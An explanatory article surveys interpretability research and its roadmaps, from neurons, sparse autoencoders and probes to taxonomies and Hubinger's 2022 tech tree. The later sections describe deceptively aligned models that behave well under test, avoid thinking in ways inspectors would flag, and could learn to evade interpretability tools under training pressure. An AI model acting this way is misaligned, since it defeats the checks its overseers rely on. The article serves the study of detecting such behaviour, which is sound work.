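# Roadmaps for transparency and interpretability research

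## What is an interpretability roadmap, and why would a field need one?

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained AI model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Some authors call this transparency. Much of the field's work is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations a neural network has learned. An interpretability roadmap is a document that organises this work by question, by tool, by what depends on what, or by intended use. Researchers have written many roadmaps, and they disagree about what should come first and what the work is for.

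### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule turns negative numbers into zero. The rule's output is the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with two inputs might have weights of 0.5 and −3. Inputs of 2 and 0 give an activation of 1. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 1 − 3 = −2, which the rule turns into 0. With only two weights, this neuron in effect computes "the first thing, unless the second".

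Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, software first splits the user's text into chunks, called tokens, and converts them to numbers. These pass through the layers, the final layer produces one new token, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains this process for general readers. The layers of most current language models also share a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron's contribution to this stream as the neuron's activation multiplied by one fixed vector, a list of numbers that never changes after training. The weights also stay the same for every question a user asks, while the activations are computed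 anew each time.

Researchers can inspect all of this arithmetic. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that researchers know the mathematics of the trained network exactly but do not know why it results in the behaviour they see. This is because designers choose the network's layout, the data and the training procedure, but training sets the weights. It adjusts millions or billions of them, a little at each step, in whatever direction improves the output. Nobody picks a weight for a purpose, so there is no record of what it is for. A weight also has no meaning on its own. The effect of the −3 above depends on what the second input carries, which depends on the weights in the layer before, and so on back to the text.

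A network may also learn a method that no person would think of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network used a version of the Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, where a person would add and carry. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

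### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents internally. Early work on image models found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, gives an example from the company. When a user asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

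One way to check such an explanation is to change the model's activations and see how its output changes. A researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is" but replaces the activation at one point in the network with one recorded while the model processed "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that point carries information about the country. Sharkey and colleagues note that the swap gives no information about anything the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

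Researchers found early on that many neurons appear not to stand for a single feature. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. The essay shows how two neurons could represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", activations of 1 and 0.5 mean "apple", and three other combinations represent the remaining concepts. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once, but if "dog" and "heart" are both present, their sum may look like "apple". Cammarata, one of the people who first found evidence for superposition, has recently disputed the hypothesis. *Neural Networks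 Are Already Clean* attributes most of the apparent messiness to faulty architectures and weak tools.

If features do overlap, something has to pull them apart, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for that. It is a second network, with two layers, which researchers train on the activations of the first. One layer turns the activations into a very long list of candidate features, nearly all of them at zero. The other rebuilds the original activations from that list. In a common version, training minimises

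$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

where $a$ stands for the original activations, $\hat a$ for the rebuilt ones, $f_i$ for the strength of each candidate feature, and $\lambda$ for how heavily training penalises a long list of active features. Among the features that Anthropic extracted this way, Amodei mentions "genres of music that express discontent". A sentence about punk might set thousands of neurons going, and the SAE's rewriting of it would be a few entries long, with that one among them.

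A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behavior. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A probe reads a network's activations without changing them. To build one for French, a researcher collects passages in French and in other languages, records the activations for each passage, and fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Probes take little compute, but they can detect only what someone has thought to look for. They also detect correlation, so a probe may succeed because the activations contain information about French that the network never uses.

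### Why the field wanted maps

Researchers had many interpretability tools, and were gaining more each year, but they did not agree on what counts as understanding a model. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, lists as unsettled which goals the field should pursue, how to grade success and how to define interpretability. The paper had about 30 contributors from 18 research organisations, according to its announcement, but it carries a notice that its views are not necessarily those of any one author.

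Researchers disagree partly about what interpretability is for. Some treat understanding as a scientific end. Engineers tend to reply that an explanation should help someone do something, and that interpretability methods should be compared with methods that ignore the model's internals. The critics whom Sharkey and colleagues cite complain that the field often skipped this comparison and judged its tools by its own standards. One of them, Krishnan, objects more fundamentally that a fairness or safety problem may have a solution that doesn't involve interpretation, so a field devoted to interpretation confuses one possible solution with the problem itself.

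Interpretability research produces attractive pictures, but it is hard to tell from looking at one whether it is accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* presented one of the more ambitious kinds, a map of what the neurons of an image model jointly represent, compiled from hundreds of thousands of examples. One such map suggested that the model distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles. The researchers tested this by pasting noodles into the corner of the image, which fooled the model 45% of the time. The result gives some reason to believe that particular map, because the experiment could have failed.

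Much work had no such check, and Sharkey and colleagues describe several resulting failures. A standard way to name a feature is to look at the inputs that activate it most, but this produces plausible names even for arbitrarily chosen directions. In the language model BERT, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that drove a model's decision gave results that did not depend on the model. Researchers who traced circuits had also mostly chosen tasks that were simple to define and study, which made the general problem look easier than it is.

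Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had earlier praised *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI, for making specific, testable claims that a field might build on. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), he argued for a map of the whole route from existing tools to the ones that safety would require, because many people who encountered interpretability could not picture that route. He thought a shared picture would help researchers work towards the goal and judge their progress, including when they could begin to trust their tools with a given safety problem. A reviewer on the forum where the tree appeared was not enthusiastic about further interpretability research, but still sent people to the tree because so many were trying to enter the field and the tree connected the work to particular risks.

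Limited time is another reason to have a roadmap. Amodei bets that interpretability will reliably diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but fears that AI may become enormously powerful before then. A field with decades to spare could explore without a plan, but if Amodei is right about the pace, researchers who study things in the wrong order could have no usable tools when they matter.

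### What goes into a roadmap

A roadmap may contain questions (such as whether anyone can tell if a model knows a certain fact), the capabilities needed to answer them, dependencies among those capabilities, predictions about what will be hard or how long it will take, and priorities. Few documents have all of these. Roadmaps commonly take five forms, which differ greatly in how much they commit their authors to.

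A taxonomy sorts methods into kinds. It can be clumsy or useful, but it contains no claims about the future. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes between methods that treat the model as a black box, attributional methods, which trace an output back to parts of the input, and work on internal mechanisms.

A list of open problems goes a step further, because calling a problem open and worth solving is a judgement. The paper by Sharkey and colleagues is the standard example. It groups its problems under methods, applications and the field's relations with society. It does not rank them all, but it does describe the kind of progress that some goals need. For example, watching for one type of bad behaviour may require understanding only a small part of what a model does, whereas formally verifying the model could require understanding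 it across every task.

A tech tree, a term from strategy games, is a diagram in which arrows lead from a problem to the problems that depend on it. In Hubinger's tree, which has eight problems, an arrow means that the earlier problem must be solved before the later one can be, but solving it may not be enough. Hubinger expected parts of the tree to be wrong and invited others to draw alternatives.

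A theory of change is an account of how research leads to a benefit. The researcher Neel Nanda compiled a long list of them for interpretability, and Hubinger quotes one, in which the field is a "force-multiplier on alignment research". In this theory, researchers would look inside a model to see why it gives misaligned answers, learn more from each experiment than they could from the model's outputs alone, and so make faster progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Any of these steps might fail even if the interpretability is excellent.

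The last form of roadmap is a target with a date. Amodei writes that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He states this target in a single line, without a plan for reaching it.

Actual documents mix these. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) calls itself a roadmap and consists largely of proposed experiments, baselines to compare them with, and three safety applications to try them on. One of those applications is checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is mostly a statement of priorities. Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

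### Three tests

A roadmap's claim that one problem must be solved before another is wrong if somebody solves the second without the first. In practice, the evidence is rarely that clear. Hubinger presents each level of the tree as solved or unsolved, but expects researchers to solve pieces of several levels in mixed order, and so makes only the weaker claim that progress on the earlier problems will speed up work on the later ones. Researchers can test this by checking whether successful work on a later problem drew on the earlier one. These tests don't apply to taxonomies, which don't put problems in order.

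A roadmap's forecasts are easier to check if they include a date and a threshold. Anthropic's target has a date, 2027, but no numbers for "reliably" and "most" and no list of problems to detect, so people could disagree about whether it has been met. Hubinger's tree has no dates but still contains many forecasts, because it includes judgements about which obstacles will be overcome with more effort and which are truly difficult.

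A roadmap can be judged by whether anyone acts on it. This is separate from whether it is right, since a field can follow a bad roadmap. Its influence is easy to overestimate. Dozens of later posts link to Hubinger's tree, but linking takes little effort, and an author may cite a roadmap to support a project already under way. Teams also change course for other reasons. Lindsey attributes the shift at Anthropic to developments such as real incidents of misbehaviour that needed investigating. Evidence of influence would be a researcher or funder who chose differently because of the roadmap.

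## By which questions have researchers sorted interpretability methods?

A taxonomy commits its authors to less than any other kind of roadmap, but it still affects how readers see the field. Suppose one team studies a network's neurons to catch a dangerous flaw and another does so to learn some biology. A survey arranged by parts of the network groups the two projects together, while one arranged by purpose separates them. Researchers have tried both arrangements and several others, and the choice affects which method seems natural for a given problem.

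### How does the model work, and what else can it tell us?

Machine learning papers often called models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, concluded that it covered several distinct ideas. Lipton argued that people ask for an interpretation when a model's score on test data does not capture everything they care about. For example, a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. Test accuracy therefore would not reveal that a hospital using the model to decide who needed care would give patients with asthma less of the treatment that had lowered their risk.

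Lipton sorted interpretability methods by two questions: "How does the model work?" for transparency, and "What else can the model tell me?" for post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation. This sense of "transparency" is narrower than the one AI safety researchers often use.

A model can be transparent as a whole, in its parts, or in its training. It is transparent as a whole, which Lipton called simulatability, if a person could take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is transparent in its parts, or decomposable, if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge on a unique solution, but nobody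 could offer a comparable guarantee for deep networks.

Post-hoc explanations give information about a model's decision without describing the mechanism that produced it. A second model might write a justification for the first model's decision. A saliency map highlights the pixels that would most change the output if altered. An explanation by example shows a doctor the earlier tumours that the model treats as most similar to the new one. All of these can help, but they can also mislead. Lipton compared them to the explanations people give for admissions decisions, which cite "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is discrimination.

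The scheme was useful for rebutting the slogan that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Nobody can simulate a linear model with a huge number of inputs. A linear model's weights can also be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has information about old age. A compact neural network could be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree.

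Safety researchers adopted the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the AI Alignment Forum, presents it as a list of questions. But the division fits mechanistic interpretability badly. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a finished model, which makes it post hoc, but they use it to find out how the model works, which is the transparency question. Lipton conceded that the division was not absolute and mentioned a similar overlap. Still, a reader who distrusts post-hoc explanations as rationalisations could distrust sparse autoencoders for the wrong reason.

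### Who tests the explanation?

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classified tests of interpretability rather than the methods themselves. They thought people need explanations only when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Software that sorts mail by postal code needs no explanation, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown it to be reliable. A complex system with safety requirements does need one, because nobody can list every way it might fail.

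Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding level of evaluation, application-grounded, tests explanations with people doing the actual task. For an explanation meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the researcher gives it to doctors and measures their diagnoses, ideally comparing the benefit with that of a human colleague's explanation. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people on simplified tasks. A participant might see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains, and optimises it. They thought this level most appropriate after someone had shown, usually with human participants, that the stand-in tracks something useful.

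They also proposed an experiment to fill in a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and in each cell a measure of how well the method helped with the task. Statistical techniques could then find which tasks need similar explanations. Each cell would require a study in a real application, so they guessed at what the table would show. They suggested that tasks differ in whether they call for a local explanation, such as why a bank rejected a particular loan, or a global one, such as what patterns the model has learned in general. They also suggested that tasks differ in how much time people have to read an explanation, since a doctor at the bedside has moments while a scientist may have hours.

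The scheme makes it easy to see how little evidence supports a method. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), reported that researchers on language models rarely did application-grounded evaluation, because it is slow and its results apply to only one use. They also use "functionally-grounded evaluation" to mean checking whether an explanation accurately reflects the model, while Doshi-Velez and Kim let the term cover any formal proxy for explanation quality. Under the broader definition, an explanation could score very well on brevity even if it describes the model inaccurately.

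The scheme has a larger gap for AI safety. In one of the suggested experiments, participants choose the better of two explanations, and a persuasive false one could win. Predicting the model's output is a stricter test, but a participant might pass it with a rule of thumb unrelated to the model's computation. Neither experiment requires anyone to look inside the model. This matters a great deal if the worry is that a model behaves well for bad reasons, though it hardly matters for a loan applicant who wants grounds for an appeal.

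### Where in the network, and for what use?

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on methods for explaining a network's internals. They sorted the methods by the part of the network each one explains: weights, single neurons, subnetworks (which include circuits), or internal representations, meaning the activations of a layer taken together. Within each group, they separated techniques that shape a network during training from those applied afterwards. They sorted by location first because how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer than when it is used.

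This arrangement helps someone who has already decided what to look at. For a single neuron, a researcher can search a dataset for the inputs that activate it most, but will learn nothing about inputs missing from the dataset. Synthesising an input avoids that limit, although one experiment found that natural examples could be more useful to people predicting a neuron's responses. Deleting the neuron gives causal evidence. If it robustly and uniquely detects dogs, the network should get worse at classifying dogs without it. However, the effect of a deletion can depend on which other neurons the researcher has also deleted. Räuker and colleagues list hazards in the same way. For instance, some neurons do nothing important, so an explanation of a neuron's function may describe one it doesn't have.

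However, where a method acts in a network is a poor guide to its purpose. Methods that stop a network from forgetting old tasks appear in two chapters, because some act on weights and others on neurons. Räuker and colleagues leave out black-box methods and methods that attribute an output to parts of the input. They say this is no judgement on the methods' value, but readers of the survey cannot find out whether a method that works from outside the network would have done the job with fewer resources. That is awkward because Räuker and colleagues concluded that interpretability research was "largely unproductive" and should produce tools that engineers can use to find and fix faults.

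Chris Olah had already sorted interpretability work by use. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger listed, in Olah's order of importance, four ways Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation.

In auditing, which came first, developers would examine what a model had learned before releasing it, and if they found something dangerous they would discard it and try again. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an auditing game. One researcher tampered with an image model, perhaps making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools. The aim was to catch problems reliably.

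The second was deliberate design. Olah hoped that developers who understood why their models worked would stop improving them by trial and error. He compared the existing practice to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges built that way may not realise what to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure, they notice when the analysis is missing.

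The third use was to give a model feedback on its process. Training normally rewards a model for its output. With good enough tools, training could also reward the model for reaching that output in an acceptable way, much as a teacher asks pupils to show their work. Olah and his coauthors saw a risk that a model would learn to make its process look acceptable in the tool when it wasn't.

Olah called the last use microscope AI. Developers would train a model to predict data, never let it act in the world, and study what it had learned. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give users the knowledge of language behind its translations instead of the translations themselves. Olah expected such systems to lose out to AI agents commercially, and put most of his hopes in the other three uses.

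Sorting by use shows that the same tool may have to meet very different standards. A tool used as a microscope is worth having if it reveals a single new fact about biology, even if it misses a hundred others, whereas an audit may have failed if it misses one dangerous flaw in a hundred. The list of uses is much less helpful for choosing a tool. It also assumes that interpretability will keep working on stronger models, which all four uses require. Olah forecast that it would, at least up to about human level.

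### Which problems remain?

*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda wrote in 2022, gives researchers specific problems to work on and was meant mainly for people new to the field. Nanda sorted the problems into nine areas, including small language models, networks trained on arithmetic, superposition, image models, and what happens inside a network during training. He also graded each problem by difficulty. A beginner with some preparation might finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks. A B problem would take at least several weeks, and a C problem might fill an internship of two or three months. D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed a plan.

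The problems were specific. One was to find the method a small network uses to add five-digit numbers. Another concerned GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When researchers deleted a component that the model used for a certain task, a later component took over its function. Nanda asked whether other components had similar backups. This matters across the field because researchers often delete a component to find out what it does, and a backup would make an important component look unimportant. Another member of the community made a spreadsheet where people could leave contact details beside a problem and look for collaborators.

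Nanda acknowledged that the list favoured problems on which a newcomer could make progress, and left out many that might matter more but were hard to define. Somebody who took it for a map of the field would conclude that most research was about small models and tidy tasks. In July 2024 Nanda added a note that the list was fairly out of date and no longer a reliable source of problems worth working on, noting for example that it had nothing on sparse autoencoders. Concrete problems go out of date in a way that Lipton's categories do not. This is partly to the list's credit, because a problem has to be definite before anyone can solve it or lose interest in it.

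The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, to which Nanda contributed, is much broader. It covers problems in methods, applications and "socio-technical" questions, and its part on methods describes two approaches to studying a network.

Reverse engineering starts from the network and works towards an explanation. The first step is decomposition, which means choosing the parts to study. Parts built in by designers, such as neurons and layers, often don't match the units of the computation. For instance, one piece of reasoning may run through many layers. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find parts that match better.

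The next step is to describe what each part does. A full description covers both what activates the part and what its activity causes later in the network. The first does not determine the second. For example, a feature that is active whenever a text mentions bats might make the word "cave" or "blind" more likely, or might have no effect on the answer.

In the last step, validation, the researcher treats the description as a hypothesis and derives a prediction that could turn out false. If the model really uses a feature to represent that the subject is an animal, then suppressing that feature should make its answers about animals worse without affecting its answers about bridges. When the prediction fails, either the description or the choice of parts may be wrong, and the researcher starts again from there. Räuker and colleagues had complained that researchers persistently skipped this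 step and presented hypotheses as conclusions.

In the second route, a researcher instead starts with a concept, such as deception or French, and looks for whatever in the network represents it. Probing is one such method, and it doesn't require decomposing the network.

Sharkey and colleagues come closest to ranking their problems when they call sound decomposition "a central problem". A poor choice of parts in the first of the three steps undermines the later steps, because no short description of a badly chosen part will be correct. They also write that many problems need solutions before many of the field's benefits can arrive. This claim is much looser than an arrow in Hubinger's tech tree, and it has to be, because a developer following the concept route can train a probe to watch for one kind of misbehaviour while decomposition remains unsolved. Decomposition therefore comes first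 for those who want to discover what is in a model, but it may not for those who already know what they are looking for.

The review's list of applications overlaps with Olah's. Both include auditing and learning from what a model knows. The review adds controlling a model's behaviour and predicting how it will act in new situations. Because the review merges the views of so many contributors, a reader cannot tell from it which problems any one of them would drop if money ran short.

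### One false answer, three methods

Suppose a language model falsely tells a user that bats are blind, and the developer wants to know why. Räuker and colleagues use this misconception to illustrate latent knowledge, which a system has but shows no sign of having. The schemes for sorting interpretability methods would lead the developer to investigate the answer in different ways.

Most kinds of transparency in Lipton's division are impractical here, because nobody can step through billions of weights by hand and theory offers no guarantee about what training produced. The practical option is to explain the answer after the fact, and the most informative way is probably by example. The developer collects many passages, records the model's activations on each, and finds the passages whose activations most resemble those for the question about bats. If these are proverbs and children's stories,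 the model may have processed a factual question as a prompt to repeat a saying. Asking the model to explain itself would be quicker, but its explanation could be plausible and unfaithful, as Lipton warns.

Räuker and colleagues sort methods by location, which leads a developer to look for where in the model the truth might be. The developer trains a probe on true and false statements about many subjects, then applies it to "bats are blind". If the probe classifies the statement as false even though the model has just asserted it, the model may have had the right information and not used it. If the probe classifies it as true, the model may have learned the misconception. The second result needs particular care because a probe can also miss the truth if it is too simple.

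Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research that explains a particular decision from research that explains how a model solves a general class of problems. A developer who asks why the model gave this one answer about bats can trace it back to the words of the prompt, but explaining false answers in general requires a mechanism, such as a set of features that determines whether the model recalls a fact or repeats a familiar phrase. The developer can test for such a mechanism by intervening on it and seeing whether the answer about bats changes. A harder test is to predict from the activations which new questions the model will get wrong. The 2025 review lists predicting such errors, often called hallucinations, among the applications of interpretability.

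The three methods could all succeed and still give different accounts. The nearest passages might be proverbs, the probe might show that the model had the truth available, and an intervention might show that the phrasing of the question determined whether the model repeated a proverb or told the truth. The probe is a sensible place to start because it takes few resources and the remedy depends on its result. Better data may help a model that has learned a falsehood, but it will help less if the model already has the fact and says something else. Only the intervention, however, gives the developer evidence about the cause. If the purpose is to help fact-checkers catch errors, Doshi-Velez and Kim would also require a test of whether they catch more of them.

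### Models built to be understood

The developer in this example wants to understand a finished model. Olah's audits, the three steps of reverse engineering and most of Nanda's problems also begin with a finished model. An alternative is to build a model whose workings are readable from the start. Räuker and colleagues covered techniques of this kind, and Sharkey and colleagues count them as a separate line of interpretability research. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys only these designs and sorts them by the principle that is supposed to make them readable.

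The oldest designs keep the mathematics simple. A generalised additive model computes

$$F(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

where $f_0$ is a constant, each $x_i$ is one input, such as a patient's age, and each $f_i$ is a curve that the model learns from data. Anyone can plot the curves and read off how much each input contributed to the prediction. But the model cannot represent an effect that depends on two inputs together unless its designers add terms for pairs, and the words of a sentence interact in far more complicated ways than that.

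Other designs constrain what passes through the network. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of concepts that people have chosen, then computes its answer from those scores alone. If the list lacks a relevant concept, the model is less accurate. Backpack language models give each word a set of fixed vectors for its different senses and build every prediction as a weighted sum of them, so people can change one sense of a word without changing the others. Mixture-of-experts models send each input to a few specialised modules, but designers usually tune the routing to spread the work evenly, not to make each module's speciality understandable. Another approach forces most of a network's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron has few connections and researchers can trace small circuits. Because such networks run inefficiently on current hardware, one team has trained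 a sparse network jointly with an ordinary one and used features from the first to label the second.

Gao and colleagues propose a test for whether a design is intrinsic. Its interpretable components must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck passes this test, but a sparse autoencoder that researchers run alongside a model does not. The neurons of an ordinary network also lie on the path of the computation, so the result depends on whether the components are interpretable. In their survey, Gao and colleagues found no accepted way to measure this. Researchers mostly rely on proxies such as sparsity, which do not reliably reflect what people can understand. This is functionally-grounded evaluation, but without the human experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to do first.

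Hybrid bottleneck models also compromise on the principle. To recover lost accuracy, they add a side channel through which other information can reach the answer. Gao and colleagues still count these models as intrinsic and describe them as trading some fidelity for capability. But if the side channel is wide enough, most of the model's reasoning could bypass the concepts, making the concept scores falsely reassuring. To prevent this, one language model of this type is trained to keep information about the chosen concepts out of the side channel, but the channel can still carry information about other concepts.

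The main doubt about readable designs is whether they work at scale. The survey reports that they can now remain competitive with ordinary designs, but also that researchers have tested most of them only at small or moderate scale. The second point matters more for the models that worry safety researchers. If a readable design did work at full scale, the decomposition problem central to the 2025 review would partly disappear, because the designers would have chosen the parts in advance. Developers would still have to want such a model. Räuker and colleagues warned that interpretable systems may go unused if they perform worse or cost more to run, and a company with a working opaque model has little reason to pay for a slower readable one.

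## What does the 2022 tech tree say must be solved first?

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* puts understanding the individual parts of a model first, followed by seven harder problems. The last is training the deception out of a model that is deceiving its developers. The tech tree concerns models that ordinary training produces. It largely sets aside models built to be readable, because Hubinger expected such designs to matter, but not to provide all the understanding that safety would eventually require.

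### Getting it right on the first try

Engineers usually improve a design by changing it and looking at the result. People who train neural networks can see how a model's outputs change, but without interpretability they cannot see how training changes its internal structure. Hubinger argued that without this feedback they would have to get the structure right on the first try. He was very sceptical that humanity could do this with almost anything, because there are bound to be unforeseen problems.

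Developers can also get feedback from a model's outputs. If they find that it gives dangerous medical advice, they can retrain it and test it again without looking inside. Hubinger's argument therefore depends on failures that tests do not reveal. He considered deceptive alignment the biggest problem of this kind. A deceptively aligned model understands something about its own training and acts aligned in order to influence its outcome. Such a model could pass every test that developers can construct and misbehave only in situations they cannot simulate, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of its aims.

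Hubinger thought success would also require other things, such as persuading leading developers to use the tools. But he considered transparency the hardest requirement to replace and the one the field was least likely to achieve by default. He also noted that transparency wouldn't help if it only revealed humanity's chances without giving anyone a way to improve them, so three of the tree's eight levels are about using interpretability tools to change a model.

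### Two axes

Hubinger's tree has two axes. One runs from inspecting a finished model, which is easier, to understanding the training process, which means knowing when and why particular features emerged. For example, researchers who inspect a model might find a part that detects cats, and if they understood the training, they could also say which property of the data produced it.

At the far end of this axis, the tools are robust to training. They still give true answers after developers have trained a model on their output. Suppose a tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and the developer would prefer that it didn't. The developer can add the tool's reading to the quantity that training minimises:

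$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,T(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for its errors on the task, $T$ for how strongly the tool indicates an interest in coins, and $\lambda$ for how much the developer cares about that reading. Training will push $T$ down, but it may do so either by removing the interest or by changing the model so that the tool no longer detects it. A tool is robust to training if a low reading after training still means the interest is gone.

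This requires more than what Hubinger called training-enforced transparency, in which developers reward a model for being easy to interpret. That approach helps interpretability tools work on the model, but it does not let developers choose what the tools find.

The other axis concerns how much the tools cover. Best-case transparency is an understanding of chosen parts of a model. Worst-case transparency means being able to establish whether a property holds anywhere in it. The most demanding version covers deceptive models too, which may be trying to evade the tools. Together the axes give this grid:

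| | Inspecting the finished model | Understanding its training | Training on the tools' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen parts of a model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Anything in a non-deceptive model | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Anything in a deceptive model | No separate level | Level 7 | Level 8 |

Hubinger expected progress along the training axis to be easier than progress in coverage. This is consistent with the numbering, which goes across each row before moving down to the next.

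The dependencies mostly follow the grid. Levels 2 and 4 both require level 1, and level 3 requires level 2. Level 5 combines levels 2 and 4, so it requires both. Level 6 requires level 3 and also extends the tools of level 5. Level 7 extends level 5 to include deceptive models, and level 8 does the same for level 6, so each requires the level it extends.

### One neuron or any neuron

Hubinger explained the difference between best case and worst case with a piece of logic. A best-case statement is about a part that somebody has picked out:

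$$\text{is\_cat\_detector}(\text{neuron\_8\_10})$$

This states that one particular neuron detects cats. A worst-case statement is about the whole model:

$$\exists n:\ \text{is\_cat\_detector}(n)$$

In words, there exists a neuron $n$ such that $n$ is a cat detector. To show that this is true, a researcher needs to find only one example, and may do so by luck with ordinary tools. To show that it is false, the researcher has to establish something about every neuron:

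$$\forall n:\ \neg\,\text{is\_cat\_detector}(n)$$

The claims that matter most for safety have this last form. According to Hubinger, alignment requires "no part of the model is dangerous", not merely "this part of the model is safe".

Even excellent best-case work can leave dangerous features unexplained. Suppose a model has one million features and researchers have explained 99% of them, finding nothing dangerous. That leaves 10,000 features. If the model has one dangerous feature, and it was equally likely to be anywhere, the chance before the search that it would end up among those 10,000 was only 1%. But researchers explain the easiest features first, so the remainder is not a random sample, and if dangerous features tend to be rare or complicated, the chance could have been far higher. If the model is actively hiding something, the percentage explained may give hardly any reassurance.

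The problem is harder if the danger lies in a combination of features that are harmless separately. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and about 10 billion of those include at least one unexplained feature. Even for the other 490 billion, knowing what each feature does alone isn't enough to know what the two do together. Hubinger also warned that deception might lie in the interactions between parts that researchers already understood. The example assumes that the explanations are correct. If one in a thousand were wrong, researchers would have 990 false explanations and wouldn't know which ones they were.

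Hubinger likened the distinction to the arithmetical hierarchy, in which logicians rank statements by the pattern of quantifiers ("there exists" and "for all") in front of them. The comparison is loose, because only quantifiers with no upper limit count toward a statement's rank, while a network has a finite number of neurons. Somebody could in principle go through them all, but there are far too many to study by hand.

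He also suggested asking where people's understanding of more familiar things would fall on the tree. In software, for example, a competent programmer can usually work out what any given function does, yet serious security flaws have survived for years in code that anyone could read. So for much of the software people write, they have something like level 1 but not level 4.

### Levels 1 to 3: chosen parts of a model

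Level 1 concerns whether researchers can understand individual components of a finished model. They work through its neurons and circuits, starting with the easiest. Hubinger would count the level as solved if they could gain a reliable understanding of most of the important parts of most trained models, even if many circuits remained unexplained.

Hubinger gave two reasons for putting level 1 first. Researchers who have never properly understood a single part can easily fool themselves about a whole model. Someone who claims that a model does no long-range planning, for example, should be able to back the claim with facts about particular circuits. Hubinger also saw level 1 as a possible route to level 4, since researchers could keep explaining parts until none remained and then look up the answer to a worst-case question. This second reason doesn't rule out other routes to level 4, so the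 case for calling level 1 necessary rests mainly on the danger of self-deception.

Hubinger also considered level 1 the most tractable. He thought scale was the only obstacle that existing circuit studies had not already faced, and he called it "absolutely a tractable problem". Later attempts to interpret large models have tested that forecast. More researchers using 2022 methods might be enough to understand a few highly important models, but understanding any new model quickly would require automating much of the work.

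Solving level 1 would do little for alignment directly, though it could speed up other alignment research. Deception might be in the parts that nobody had explained. A model that knew people might inspect it could also avoid thinking in ways that would look suspicious. If researchers found deception by chance, they could change the training to discourage it, but they would have no reason to believe that it was gone rather than just undetectable.

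Level 2 concerns whether researchers can understand how training produced a model's parts. They would succeed if they could reliably understand most of the important changes during training, including what in the data or the training procedure caused them. Level 2's dependence on level 1 is the hardest in the tree to dispute, because nobody can explain how a model changed without understanding at least one version of it.

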